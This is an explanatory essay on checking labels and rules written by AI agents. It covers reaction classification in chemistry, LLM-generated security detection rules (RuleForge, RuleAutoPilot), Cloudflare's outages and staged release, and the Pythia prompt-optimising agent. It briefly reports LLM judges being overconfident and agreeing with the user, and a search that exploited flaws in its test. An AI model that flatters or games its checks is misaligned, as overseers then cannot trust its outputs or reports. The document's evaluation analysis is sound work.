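One class of reactions removes a protecting group, a temporary cap that chemists put on a reactive part of a molecule, from alcohols. Another removes it from phenols, which have the same oxygen–hydrogen group attached to an aromatic ring. A broad alcohol rule also matches many phenols, so if it comes first, the classifier never reaches the phenol rule for them. Both classes can get the right label if the phenol rule comes first.

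To find a good order, the team ran every rule on 665,675 reactions, about 3.3 billion combinations. It recorded the misfires in a graph with a point for each class. An arrow from A to B shows how many of B's reactions A's rules match, and is a reason to put B before A.

Sometimes two classes misfire on each other. If A's rules match 90 of B's reactions and B's rules match 10 of A's, putting B first leaves 10 misfires and putting A first leaves 90. Finding the best order for thousands of classes is too slow, so the team used an approximation. It grouped classes that misfire on one another, directly or in a circle, and then sorted the groups, which is easy because no circles remain between them. Within each group, it put first the classes whose reactions drew many misfires and whose rules caused few.

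This order removed 95.8% of the misfires. The remaining 4.2% came from 215 groups in which no order could satisfy every class. The team also tried three random orders of the same rules. The table shows covered accuracy, the percentage of labeled reactions whose label was correct.

| Test set and tier | Planned order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Common reactions weighted by frequency, tier 3 | 90.1 | 70.5 |
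| One reaction per template, tier 3 | 86.8 | 77.5 |
| Common reactions weighted by frequency, tier 5 | 78.3 | 41.1 |
| One reaction per template, tier 5 | 68.5 | 54.3 |

The individual rules are the same in every column, so a reviewer could approve all 4,964 one by one and still miss a loss of almost 20 percentage points. The two LLVM rules that undo each other raised the same problem, but they can hang the compiler, whereas a badly ordered classifier just returns another plausible name.

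The planned order probably had a small unfair advantage, because the graph seems to have included the test reactions. This is unlikely to explain much of the gap, since there are so many reactions and comparatively few rules. A cleaner test would build the order from training reactions alone. Anyone who adds a rule needs to test it against the whole library again, because a broad new rule near the top can change labels that the classifier used to get right.

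### High scores against the system's own labels

The second mode, Hybrid strict, is more accurate. A small neural network first predicts the third-tier class. The program then tries only the exact templates in that class and gives a label only if one of them reproduces the recorded product. On the frequency-weighted test set, this mode assigned the expected class to 97.9% of reactions at the third tier and 83.4% at the fifth, where reagents matter.

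The test reactions were new to the neural network, but the same agents had labeled both the test and training reactions, so the team describes the result as a measure of internal consistency. The 97.9% shows that the network learned to reproduce the agents' labels. It would be just as high if the agents had consistently given one type of reaction the wrong name.

To look for wrong labels, the team used a method from *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) that works without knowing the right ones. The data are split into five parts, and a model is trained on the existing labels in four of them and then predicts the fifth. This is repeated until every example has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on that example. The probability the model gives to an example's existing label is called its self-confidence, and a low value suggests that the label may be wrong.

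Some classes are harder to predict than others, so the method sets a separate threshold for each class, equal to the average self-confidence of the examples with that label. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for amide formation and 0.7 for ester formation. For a reaction labelled "amide formation", the model gives that class a probability of 0.2 and ester formation 0.75. Since 0.75 is above the ester threshold, the method counts the reaction as a probable ester formation, which it would not do if the probability were 0.65.

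The method flagged 2.19% of the LLM's labels and 0.59% of NameRXN's. Because a finer taxonomy creates more chances for error, the team used only the first three tiers of its own taxonomy, which gave the two systems a similar number of classes.

### Why consistent errors stay hidden

Northcutt and colleagues assume that each label goes wrong independently, with a probability that depends only on the true class. For example, people may label a few photos of leopards as jaguars. Most leopard photos have the right label, so the model learns what a leopard looks like and the mistakes stand out.

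The method will probably miss errors that spread through templates. Suppose a template with 20 reactions has the wrong label. When the model predicts four of them, the other 16 are in its training data, with the same chemical change and the same wrong label. The model will probably predict the wrong label with confidence, so the method will flag none of the 20.

One remedy is to keep all reactions with the same template in the same part of the data. The team did this when it trained the neural network for its classifier, but apparently not when it estimated the label noise. Grouping reactions by template would still not be enough if the LLM misunderstood a whole type of reaction, because many similar templates would then have the same wrong label.

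*Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) already warned that if one mechanism labelled all the data, high accuracy on a test set may only mean that a model has fitted the mechanism's systematic errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 labelled documents, found that many errors followed the same pattern throughout the dataset. A model trained on the labels gave high confidence to wrong labels, so the auditors had to rely on human review.

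LLM labels seem especially likely to contain such patterns. *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026) treats an LLM's errors as concentrated in particular regions of the data. Its correction method outperformed a competing method in eight of ten comparisons even when the labels came from a newer model.

Confident learning is still worth running, since it takes little compute and finds isolated labeling errors. But it mainly measures how predictable the labels are. NameRXN applies fixed rules, so its labels are easy to predict whether they are right or wrong. The gap between 2.19% and 0.59% therefore doesn't show that NameRXN is almost four times as accurate.

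### From 2.19% to 0.33%

The EPFL team argued that many of its flagged labels were not errors. It examined 600 flagged reactions, 1.95% of a test set of 30,802. The LLM's label and the neural network's prediction for these reactions formed 321 distinct pairs of classes. Another LLM judged whether the two classes in each pair overlapped.

The judge attributed 487 of the 600 reactions to unclear boundaries between classes and found partial overlap in 11. The remaining 102 were genuine errors, which gives an error rate of 102/30,802, or 0.33%. The team describes this as comparable to NameRXN's 0.59%.

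The two figures don't measure the same thing, because NameRXN's 0.59% has had no such adjustment and may also include unclear boundaries. If a judge also upheld 17% of NameRXN's flags, its rate would fall to 0.10%, but nobody has done this, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The fairest comparison available is 2.19% against 0.59%, though both measure predictability.

Some adjustment seems justified, however. The most common confusion, in 117 reactions, was between "amination of heteroaryl halides" and "nucleophilic aromatic substitution". The first name describes the starting material and the second the mechanism, so one reaction can fit both. It would be harsh to call either label wrong in such cases, but a chemist who searches for one class will miss reactions filed under the other.

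The judge was sometimes too lenient. It had only the definitions of the two classes, not the reaction, so it could assess whether the classes were similar but not which one was right. For example, it treated the synthesis of five-membered and six-membered rings as a boundary case, although a chemist can tell them apart by counting the atoms in the new ring. If 80 of the 487 boundary cases were errors, the adjusted rate would rise to NameRXN's 0.59%.

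A second labeller with different habits would give better evidence. The held-out labels in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) came from the same source as the training labels, so the study compared them with an independent labeller's. The two sets disagreed on 37 items, about 3.5% of the total. The study's model was wrong on 39.9% of those items and 12.2% of the others, so the disagreements did point to problem cases.

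The EPFL team already had a second set of labels for its reactions from NameRXN. The team compared the two estimated noise rates but did not match the labels one by one, which would require a table of equivalent classes. Even a table of the few hundred most common classes could reveal errors that one system makes consistently and the other doesn't.

### What three chemists found

The strongest evidence comes from three chemists who graded the labels of 69 reactions from academic papers published in 2025 or later. For each reaction, they saw one label from the LLM system and one from NameRXN, in random order and without knowing which was which. Each chemist graded every reaction, so each system received 207 grades. The table gives the percentage of grades in each category.

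| Labels | Correct | Acceptable but imprecise | Wrong | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM system, all 69 reactions | 82.6 | 6.3 | 8.2 | 2.9 |
| LLM system, 47 reactions covered by its patent-based rules | 90.1 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| LLM system, 22 reactions its rules could not label | 66.7 | 7.6 | 16.7 | 9.1 |
| NameRXN, all 69 reactions | 61.8 | 17.9 | 7.2 | 13.0 |

These results, from a library that agents built without years of manual work, support much of the team's case that agents can match expert curation. The two systems had almost the same share of wrong labels, 17 grades out of 207 against 15, and the LLM's labels were correct more often because they were more specific. The chemists' grades favoured one system over the other in 61 reactions, and favoured the LLM in 47 of those.

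The comparison used NameRXN 3.7.0, and NextMove Software had reached version 3.7.7 by January 2026. The EPFL team notes that newer versions recognise more classes, so the current version might be more precise.

Accuracy also differed between familiar and unfamiliar chemistry, which the average doesn't show. When the rules could not label a reaction, the five agents assigned it to an existing class or created a new one. Their labels were correct in only two thirds of the grades. The team suggests that the agents did worse because they were given one reaction instead of up to five, because academic reactions are often unusual, and because the LLM's training data probably included fewer of them.

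The 66.7% is uncertain because it is based on only 22 reactions. Counting each reaction as one observation gives a 95% range of roughly 46% to 83%, compared with 78% to 96% for the covered reactions. The chemists also agreed only moderately with one another, with a score of about 0.40 for the LLM's labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so some of the apparent errors may be differences of opinion.

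The chemists marked 4.3% of the labels wrong on covered chemistry, about 13 times the automatic estimate, an adjusted noise rate of 0.33%. The academic reactions may be harder than the patent reactions behind the lower figure, so some of the difference could be real. But the automatic estimate would miss a mistake that the agents make every time, while the chemists could have noticed it.

The 69 reactions can represent at most 69 of the 14,073 classes, or about half a percent. A larger sample would not have to be enormous. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes statistical methods that correct an overall estimate by combining many LLM labels with a small set of expert ones. One of these methods requires the expert sample to be large enough, representative and trustworthy. For this library, that would mean including patent reactions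 as well as academic ones, and more of the newly created classes.

### Leaving a reaction without a label

When no template reproduces the recorded product, Hybrid strict returns no class. Abstaining is one of the system's best guardrails, because a wrong label, unlike a missing one, usually goes unnoticed.

The mode labelled about 99% of reactions on the frequency-weighted patent test, but 64.0% of 9,296 academic reactions from 2025 and later. The drop shows how much of the newer chemistry lies outside the library. NameRXN labelled 89.3% of the same academic reactions. The EPFL system labelled 80.6% of 57,234 ring-forming reactions, compared with 73.7% for NameRXN, although those reactions came from the same patent collection as the EPFL system's rules.

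These percentages don't measure accuracy, because neither set had trusted labels. A program that called every reaction an amide formation would score 100%. Abstention also can't prevent a wrong label, because the classifier assigns one whenever a template in the predicted class fits.

The team then ran the agents on 2,990 of the academic reactions that the rules had left unlabelled. The agents labelled 2,911 of them, raising the total to 8,861 of 9,296 (95.3%), more than NameRXN covered. Across these and another 960 reactions with more complex changes, the agents added 1,942 entries to the taxonomy.

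Many of the additions make good chemical sense. One is the first step of a selenium-based method that chemists have used since the 1970s. The method is common in academic work but rare in drug patents because regulators restrict selenium as an impurity, so the original library had only the later steps. An expert curator would probably have added the same class, but much more slowly.

But the extra coverage also adds errors. If the chemists' grades held for all 8,861 reactions, about 256 of the 5,950 labels from the rules would be wrong, as would about 486 of the 2,911 from the agents. The agents would then have supplied a third of the labels and two thirds of the errors. This estimate is rough because the grades for the agents' labels rest on only 22 reactions, but it is a good reason to mark those labels as provisional until a chemist has reviewed the class or several more reactions have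 confirmed it.

Provisional labels are useful only if they stay marked as provisional when people share the data. *SynRXN* (Phan, Nguyen Song and Stadler, 2026) offers a model for this. It is a collection of reaction datasets that records the source of each dataset and gives it a version number and a checksum, a short code that reveals whether a file has changed. The checksum lets someone find out which version of the data a later model used, though it can't show that a label is right.

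Labelling by template also makes labels easy to repair. Correcting one template fixes the labels of all its reactions, provided the database still records which template each label came from. Rules are harder to repair, because someone also has to rewrite any rule based on a wrong label and then work out the order again.

A reaction recorded in a patent doesn't change after an agent writes a rule for it, but attackers can change their methods once a security detection rule begins to catch them.

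## Security detection rules: RuleForge, RuleAutoPilot and staged release

A detection rule describes a pattern in web requests, network traffic or computer logs that suggests an attack. When something matches the pattern, the system may raise an alert, block the request or just record it. *RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes such rules for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. One of its rules covers a flaw in an add-on for Jira, a project-tracking program. A page in the add-on returns whichever file the request names. If an attacker puts "../../" ("go up two folders") in the file name, the page may return private files from elsewhere on the server.

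RuleForge's rule flags a request only if it is for that page and has "../../" in its query, the part of the address after the question mark. The first condition alone would flag everyone who uses the page. The rule may still miss attackers who encode those characters, because it catches the encoded form only if the system decodes requests before checking them.

### Why a bad rule can look good

Security engineers call an alert about something harmless a false positive. This section calls it a "false alarm", because "false positive" could also mean a bad rule that a checker accepts.

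Attacks are so rare that even a very accurate rule can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one request in a million is an attack, and a rule catches every attack but also fires on one harmless request in 10,000. In ten million requests, it flags ten attacks and about 1,000 harmless requests. About 99% of its alerts are false, even though it classifies 99.99% of requests correctly.

Real security teams face similar proportions. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) cite measurements from one security centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them, or two to 13 a day, came from true attacks. Another 49% correctly matched the rule's pattern but were triggered by activity that had a legitimate business reason.

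Test data rarely include the harmless requests that would expose a bad rule. Garg and colleagues point out that a vulnerability's description may contain examples of malicious requests, but it contains no harmless ones that resemble them. One of RuleForge's candidate rules flagged any request with a single quotation mark in one of its values. That rule catches a common attack on databases, but it would also flag a search for the surname O'Brien.

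AWS prioritizes avoiding false alarms over catching every attack, because a false alarm marks an ordinary user as a bad actor. But missed attacks matter too, and attackers can work around a rule once they know what it matches. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite an experiment in which Uetz and colleagues evaded nearly half of a set of widely used rules in a live company network.

### How RuleForge writes and tests a rule

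The US National Vulnerability Database added more than 48,000 entries in 2025. These included over 15 times as many high-severity vulnerabilities as an internal AWS team could cover with handwritten rules. According to Amazon, an analyst used to study code that exploited a vulnerability, write a rule, run it on traffic logs, adjust it and send it to a colleague for review.

RuleForge starts from the templates of Nuclei, an open-source vulnerability scanner. Each template describes a vulnerability and gives examples of malicious requests. RuleForge downloads new templates every week and ranks them, giving priority to vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. For each template it selects, an LLM writes five candidate rules in parallel, each with a different amount of randomness. The LLM can refine each candidate up to five times. When a candidate fails a check, the next prompt includes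 the reason.

The first check uses ten synthetic requests, seven malicious and three harmless, which an LLM also writes. Because the LLM sometimes labels its own test cases wrongly, a rule may get two of the ten wrong and still pass. This makes the check very weak at catching rules that raise false alarms. A rule that catches all seven attacks fails only if it also flags all three harmless requests. If such a rule flags half of all harmless requests, its chance of passing is 1 − (½)³, or 87.5%.

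Next comes an LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which answers two questions about each rule:

- What is the probability that the rule misses some of the malicious requests described for this vulnerability?
- What is the probability that the rule targets a feature that only correlates with the vulnerability?

A Jira rule that flagged every visit to the vulnerable page would do badly on the second question. RuleForge subtracts each answer from 1 to get a sensitivity score and a specificity score. A rule must score at least 0.5 for sensitivity and 0.7 for specificity, and the higher threshold for specificity reflects the priority on avoiding false alarms. If a rule misses either threshold, RuleForge sends the judge's reasoning back to the model that writes the rules.

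RuleForge then runs the surviving rules on a random sample of real web traffic, up to five billion records a month. A rule proceeds if it matches between 10 and 500 internet addresses. These limits stop rules that are far too broad or that match almost nothing. The lower limit may also reject a sound rule for a vulnerability that nobody has attacked yet.

AWS compares the matching addresses with its records of known attackers, some of which come from MadPot, its network of decoy servers. The rule passes if more than 70% of the addresses are malicious. So a rule that matches 500 addresses could pass even if 149 of them belong to ordinary users. The check also tests the sender more than the request, so a rule that matches some quirk of a popular scanning tool could pass even if the quirk has nothing to do with the vulnerability.

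These traffic checks cover only rules that don't examine the body of a request, which holds data such as a submitted form. Garg and colleagues consider the risk of false alarms highest for these rules. The other rules depend on the synthetic tests, the judge and a security engineer, who reviews every rule before it enters service.

### How far to trust the judge

Garg and colleagues tested the judge on 100 generated examples. They multiplied the judge's two scores to get an overall confidence score and compared this with the result of the address check.

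The judge's AUROC was 0.75, which means that it scores a randomly chosen good rule above a randomly chosen bad one 75% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. Its expected calibration error was 0.17. This is the average gap between the judge's scores and the actual share of good rules, measured across groups of rules with similar scores. If a group's average score were 0.8, a gap of 0.17 would mean that 63% or 97% of its rules were good.

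An AUROC of 0.75 is useful for ranking rules but weak for deciding which ones to admit. If the scores of good and bad rules follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that keeps 80% of the good rules also lets through about 46% of the bad ones. Passing that threshold multiplies the odds that a rule is good by only about 1.8.

The test also used the address check's results as the correct answers, so the judge scored higher when it predicted that check's mistakes. The address check doesn't apply to rules that examine request bodies, so the test probably provides little evidence of the judge's accuracy on those rules, which depend on the judge most.

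Claude models both wrote and judged the rules, which could make the judge too generous. In a comparison with human experts on nine rules, the judge's reasoning matched the experts' on six, including the rule about quotation marks. On the other three, it was overconfident and missed limitations that the experts had found, which may be a sign of this generosity. Nine rules are too few to estimate how often this happens.

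### Why asking for flaws worked better

An earlier version asked the model to state its confidence in each rule as it wrote it. The scores were always between 0.7 and 0.9, and Garg and colleagues found no useful difference between the scores of good and bad rules, so no threshold would have reliably separated them.

Moving the question to a separate judge helped, and so did rewording it. The judge ranked rules better, and its scores were closer to the true rates, when it was asked for the probability that a rule was wrong rather than the probability that it was right. The wording can matter because an LLM's answers to the two questions don't necessarily add up to 1, as the probabilities should.

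Garg and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that LLMs tend to be overconfident and to agree with the user. If a question implies that the rule is correct, a model that simply agrees will miss the rule's mistakes. Asking about flaws at least prompts the model to look for them. Specific questions also worked better than general ones about false positives and false negatives. RuleForge's two questions came from discussions about what human reviewers look for.

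### What the experiment and the production figures show

To test whether the judge improved the rules, Garg and colleagues generated rules for 50 vulnerabilities twice. The first run used only the synthetic tests and gave the model the number passed. The second added the judge's scores and gave the model the judge's reasoning when a score was too low.

Both runs produced the same number of good rules, but the run with the judge had 67% fewer false positives, which here seems to mean bad rules that passed, and 71% fewer rules that matched no addresses. This is encouraging, because a stricter checker usually rejects some good rules too. But the second run changed two things at once, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from filtering and how much from better feedback. The percentages also come without counts, so the 67% could be a fall from three bad rules to one or from 30 to ten.

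The paper's abstract and conclusion present the 67% as a production result, but the only measurement the paper describes is this experiment. The main production figure is a 336% productivity advantage over human rule-writing in the last four months of 2025. If that means 336% more rules, RuleForge produced about 4.4 for every handwritten one. AWS withholds the absolute numbers to avoid revealing which attacks it can detect. It also gives no error rate for the rules in service, so the 336% measures the system's output but not the quality of its rules.

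AWS could have produced more rules, but it limited how many vulnerabilities entered the system so that the engineers reviewing the rules could keep up. Human review limits how much such an agent can increase output. Suppose an engineer needs four hours to write a rule and a colleague needs one hour to review it. An agent that writes rules instantly can then raise the team's output fivefold at most. To increase it further, the team would have to review each rule less carefully or find automatic checks good enough to replace part of the review.

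In a small trial, RuleForge worked from plain text, such as security advisories, instead of Nuclei templates. It could decline to write a rule if the text contained too little information. It wrote rules for eight of ten vulnerabilities, and human reviewers considered four of them usable, some only after small changes. They most often rejected a rule because no rule that inspects web requests could have detected the attack.

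Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Syntax*, found a similar gap between rules that run and rules that experts would deploy. They tested older open-weight models on rules for Snort, a network traffic monitor. For the best models, up to about 90% of the rules had valid syntax. But ten security experts judged only 37.5% of the rules they saw to be correct and deployable, even though the researchers had already removed those with invented details or bad explanations. The experts mainly complained that the rules were too general and would cause false alarms. Ten of the 11 earlier systems the researchers reviewed had no step for human feedback.

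### RuleAutoPilot: running each rule before accepting it

*RULEAUTOPILOT* (Ur Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu, 2026) relies on execution instead of an LLM judge. The system writes rules for Suricata, another program that monitors network traffic. It starts from a recording of the traffic that malware produces on an isolated machine.

Most of that traffic is harmless background activity, such as checks for software updates. RuleAutoPilot splits the recording into flows, each a conversation between two computers, and filters out those that resemble known harmless ones. This removes 88.8% of the background flows and 2.0% of the relevant ones. An LLM then picks suspicious flows from the rest and writes rules for them.

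Each rule has to pass three checks in Suricata itself:

1. Suricata can load the rule without an error.
2. The rule fires on the malware recording that it came from.
3. The rule stays silent on 600 recordings of harmless programs.

If a rule fails, a repair agent receives the error message or the traffic that caused the problem and has up to three attempts to fix the rule. Simple mistakes, such as a reversed traffic direction, have a predefined correction that needs no LLM.

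The system generated 2,530 rules from 1,296 malware recordings, and 2,091 of them (82.6%) passed every check on the first attempt. The repair agent attempted 247 fixes, of which 124 succeeded. It repaired 61% of the rules that had failed to fire on the malware, but only 40% of those with syntax errors. Some repaired rules loaded without errors but still searched the wrong part of the traffic.

Ur Rehman and colleagues compared the generated rules' alerts with those of Emerging Threats Open, a public library of expert-written rules. Suppose the expert rules flag four flows in a recording, and the generated rules flag six, including three of those four. Precision, the share of flows flagged by the generated rules that the expert rules also flag, is 3/6. Recall, the share of flows flagged by the expert rules that the generated rules also flag, is 3/4. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision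 × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.6.

The researchers then kept the LLM's original rules fixed and switched on the checks and their repairs one at a time. The false-alarm rate in the table is the percentage of harmless recordings that triggered an alert.

| Checks in use | F1 | Rules that load (%) | Rules that fire on the malware (%) | False-alarm rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.443 | 81.8 | 72.1 | 0.091 |
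| Syntax | 0.456 | 85.2 | 71.5 | 0.091 |
| Syntax and malware | 0.537 | 85.2 | 80.9 | 0.128 |
| Syntax, malware and harmless traffic | 0.539 | 85.3 | 81.1 | 0.006 |

The syntax check removed or repaired rules that Suricata couldn't load. These had never detected anything, so F1 hardly changed. The malware check dealt with rules that loaded but never fired, and it brought most of the gain in detection. It also raised the false-alarm rate by about 40%, probably because some of the repaired rules also fired on harmless traffic. The last check removed nearly all of these false alarms but barely affected F1, so a developer who watched only F1 might have dropped it.

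The false-alarm rate of 0.006% seems to be an average over the rule sets, one for each malware recording. The final test used 200 harmless recordings, so 1,296 sets make 259,200 pairings, and 0.006% of those is about 16 false alarms. If someone installed all the rules together and each false alarm came from a different recording, the library would raise alerts on 16 of the 200 harmless recordings, or 8%. The whole library can therefore raise too many false alarms even if each rule set raises very few.

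The harmless recordings are also a limited sample of ordinary traffic. The 200 test recordings did not overlap with the 600 used for the third check, but all 800 came from the same collection of programs running in an isolated machine. They may not represent an office network, which also carries traffic from video calls, old printers and in-house software. The held-out invoices from London were a similarly limited sample.

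### What agreement with experts leaves out

The F1 score penalises a generated rule that detects the malware by a valid sign the expert rules don't use. It also can't reward a rule for being better than the experts' rule. But many low scores were real failures. F1 was zero in 306 of the 1,296 recordings, and in 211 of these the system produced no valid rule.

Every malware recording in the test triggered at least one expert rule, so the test covers only malware that existing rules can detect. It provides less evidence about the new attacks for which an agent would be most valuable. The agent's rules did carry over to other recordings from the same malware family, where they achieved an F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.75 for the expert rules.

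Rules with similar F1 scores can also produce very different numbers of alerts for analysts to read. Ur Rehman and colleagues compared their system, RuleAutoPilot, with the general coding agent Claude Code on a subset of 200 recordings, using Claude Opus 5 for both. RuleAutoPilot had an F1 score of 0.656 and Claude Code 0.623. But RuleAutoPilot's rules flagged about 1.5 times as many flows as the expert rules did, while Claude Code's flagged 11 times as many.

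Despite these gaps, running a rule gives much better evidence that it works than reading it does. Other recent systems, such as the one in *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues, 2026), use an LLM judge to validate rules. A judge can assess whether a rule resembles a good one, but not whether it loads, fires on the attack or ignores harmless traffic.

Testing rules only in a prototype can also overstate how well they work. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026) tested one set of generated rules on 50 held-out attacks. The rules fired on 31 attacks in a Python prototype and 30 in the project's own engine, but on only 15 in a real log-search system of the kind security teams use.

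### How a rule goes silent after admission

Later edits can make a sound rule unsound. When a rule causes too many false alarms, an analyst usually adds an exclusion, a condition under which the rule doesn't raise an alert. For example, one rule detects programs that read the memory of the Windows process that handles passwords. In November 2021 a maintainer made a one-line edit to exclude a standard Windows program because it had been setting off the rule.

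Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of such edits in SigmaHQ, a public library of human-maintained detection rules. They found 1,642 edits that added exclusions and 304 that removed them. An estimated 86.7% of the exclusions were still in force after three years. Exclusions on the only rule for an attack technique lasted as long as those on rules whose technique was also covered by other rules, so the maintainers don't seem to have reviewed the riskiest exclusions first.

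Each exclusion may be sensible when someone adds it, but attackers can exploit many of them. For about 64% of the exclusions that name a file or folder, an attacker without special privileges could make the rule ignore malware by giving the malware the right file name.

This is a form of silent contamination, and the drop in alerts even looks like an improvement. People usually review a rule because it fires. An exclusion stops the rule from firing, so it also removes the reason to review the exclusion. Agents that adjust rules automatically could add exclusions much faster than people do. An expiry date on each exclusion would force a review, and a log of the events it suppresses would give the reviewer something to examine.

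### Trial runs, limits and staged release

Since no test before admission can reproduce all real traffic, the safest next step is to run a new rule on live traffic without letting it block anyone. Cloudflare (2025), whose network carries traffic for many websites, describes this process in its account of an outage on 5 December 2025. Each of its rules has a filter, which selects requests, and an action, such as "block", "log" or "skip". The company evaluates new rules in an internal logging system before offering them to customers. If a log-only rule flags O'Brien's search, engineers can find the error in the log, and O'Brien still gets the results.

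The next step is to let the rule act on a small share of traffic, then gradually increase that share. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published after two outages, describes how the company already released software this way. Each service's team defines in advance which measurements would show success or failure. A new version goes first to Cloudflare's employees, then to free users, then to a growing share of customers. If a measurement gets worse, the system automatically returns to the previous version.

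Limits on size and match volume add a simple safeguard. If a rule matched 200 addresses in testing and suddenly matches 200,000, the cause could be a fault or a real wave of attacks, so it makes sense to switch the rule from blocking to logging until someone has checked.

A staged release works best for failures that are frequent and obvious. Suppose a rule wrongly blocks one visitor in 100,000. If the first stage covers 50,000 visitors, there is a 61% chance that the rule wrongly blocks none of them. A larger stage would include some wrongly blocked visitors, but the overall error rate would hardly change. To catch such a rule, the team has to measure false alarms directly, for example by following up complaints from blocked visitors.

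### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare released its software in stages, but it sent configuration, the settings and data that the software reads, to its whole network within seconds. On 18 November 2025, a faulty configuration file spread this way and caused the company's worst outage since 2019. An ordinary database query, not an AI agent, had generated the file automatically, and a machine-learning model used it. A discovery agent's rules could spread in the same way.

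The file belonged to Bot Management, which scores how likely each request is to come from a program instead of a person. The file lists the features, or request traits, that the scoring model uses. The query built a new file every five minutes so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bots (Cloudflare, 2025).

At 11:05 UTC engineers changed the permissions on the database. The query looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying the database. Until then it had access to only one database, but the new permissions also gave it access to the underlying copy, so it returned duplicate entries. The error came from an old, unstated assumption that only one database would be visible, not from a fault in the new permissions or a change to the query.

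The software that read the file reserved memory for at most 200 features, far above the 60 or so in use. The duplicates pushed the file over this limit. The software crashed instead of rejecting the file and keeping the old one, and visitors to Cloudflare customers' websites saw error pages.

The engineers had only partly rolled out the permissions change, so the query produced a good file or a bad one depending on which part of the database it ran on. The network failed, recovered and failed again. This pattern and an unrelated failure of Cloudflare's status page led the team to suspect an attack. At 14:24 they stopped the system from producing new files, and by 14:30 they had sent out an older file that worked. Most traffic then recovered, and all services were back to normal by 17:06.

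Some customers were still on an older version of Cloudflare's software, which didn't crash or show errors when it loaded the same file, but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers with rules that blocked bots would have turned away large numbers of real people. The crash on the newer software was obvious within minutes, but if the older version had been the only one, the first sign of trouble might have been complaints from visitors.

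The size limit also caught this file only because it was so large. If the duplicates had brought it to 150 features, it would have passed. A check for duplicate entries, or for a sudden increase in size from the previous file, would have addressed the duplication itself.

### Safeguards that need tests of their own

Less than three weeks later, one of Cloudflare's safeguards caused the outage of 5 December. The company was gradually releasing the main change to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. When an internal tool for testing rules couldn't handle the change, engineers turned the tool off with a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a faulty rule. The kill switch used the system that reached the whole network within seconds.

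Cloudflare had used the kill switch before, but never on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. Using it on such a rule triggered a years-old bug in the older software. The bug affected about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for 25 minutes. A kill switch or a rollback is itself a change to a live system, so it needs regular tests on every type of rule it may have to disable.

By May 2026 Cloudflare had built a system called Snapstone, which releases configuration in stages, monitors the effects and reverses changes that cause trouble. If a program can't read a new file, it now keeps the last one that worked. If no such file is available, it either lets traffic through or stops it, depending on which does less harm. For bot scores, Cloudflare chose to let traffic through, which admits some bots for a while but is better than taking websites offline. Cloudflare expects the November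 file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it.

Staged release gives attackers more time. Ur Rehman and colleagues note that attackers were active on vulnerable machines within five days of the React flaw's disclosure. But a release that takes a few hours uses little of that time, and Cloudflare concluded that it rarely needs to change its whole network almost instantly.

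Rollback also depends on knowing which earlier version was good. Cloudflare had a file that had worked that morning, but choosing a version is harder when an agent's quality swings from one iteration to the next, as it does with Pythia.

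## Pythia: an optimising agent whose quality swings between iterations

Pythia is an agent that rewrites its own instructions for finding symptoms in doctors' notes. In *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) tested it on shortness of breath (in 23% of the notes), chest pain (12%) and the "brain fog" of Long COVID (3%). For all three symptoms, the seventh version of the instructions did worse than the first. For brain fog, the share of cases Pythia found swung between all and none.

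The instructions, or prompt, work like a rule for when to mark a note as positive, and a hospital could store them and run them on millions of notes. The kernel archive went wrong because a search could exploit flaws in its test. Pythia's test had no such flaws, but for brain fog it contained too few cases to tell a good prompt from a bad one.

### How Pythia rewrites its prompt

Clinicians had labelled 400 notes for each symptom. Pythia worked on half of them, the development set, and the researchers kept the other half as a validation set. The first prompt contained only the symptom's name. One model, Llama 3.1 70B, carried out every step that needed an LLM:

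1. The model reads each development note and answers yes or no.
2. The program computes sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model finds, and specificity, the share of the other notes that it correctly marks "no".
3. If one of these misses its target, Pythia works on that one. If both do, it starts with sensitivity.
4. The model explains each error of the relevant kind, then turns the explanations into a new prompt.

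The model adds signs to look for when it needs to raise sensitivity, and exclusions when it needs to raise specificity. One broad exclusion can make it reject notes that it used to accept, which the next round then has to recover. Cagan and colleagues describe a cycle of such overcorrections.

If a prompt's F1 score is lower than the previous one's, Pythia returns to the previous prompt and shows the model the failed version as an example to avoid. But this safeguard compares each prompt only with the one just before it. Suppose a prompt scores 0.40 and the next scores 0.10. Pythia goes back to the first prompt and writes a third, which scores 0.15. Since 0.15 is higher than 0.10, Pythia continues from the third prompt, even though the first scored much higher.

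*TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) studies this weakness in general. If each change is allowed to lower a task category's score by two points relative to the current version, ten changes can lower it by 20. If the comparison is always with the starting version, the total loss stays near two points, apart from measurement error. In 13 of 30 runs of a prompt-editing loop that checked only the average score, a category dropped below its limit at some stage while the average rose. The loss was never visible in the final prompt. No category dropped below its limit in any of the 30 runs when the loop compared each category with its starting level or its best level so far.

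### How 95% accuracy can be worse than nothing

The validation set contained 200 notes, six of them with brain fog. The paper gives only the rounded 3%, but one of its results confirms the count. A word list written by experts flagged all 200 notes and had an F1 of 0.058. With six true cases, its precision would be 6/200 = 0.03 and its sensitivity 1, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.03 × 1 / 1.03 = 0.058.

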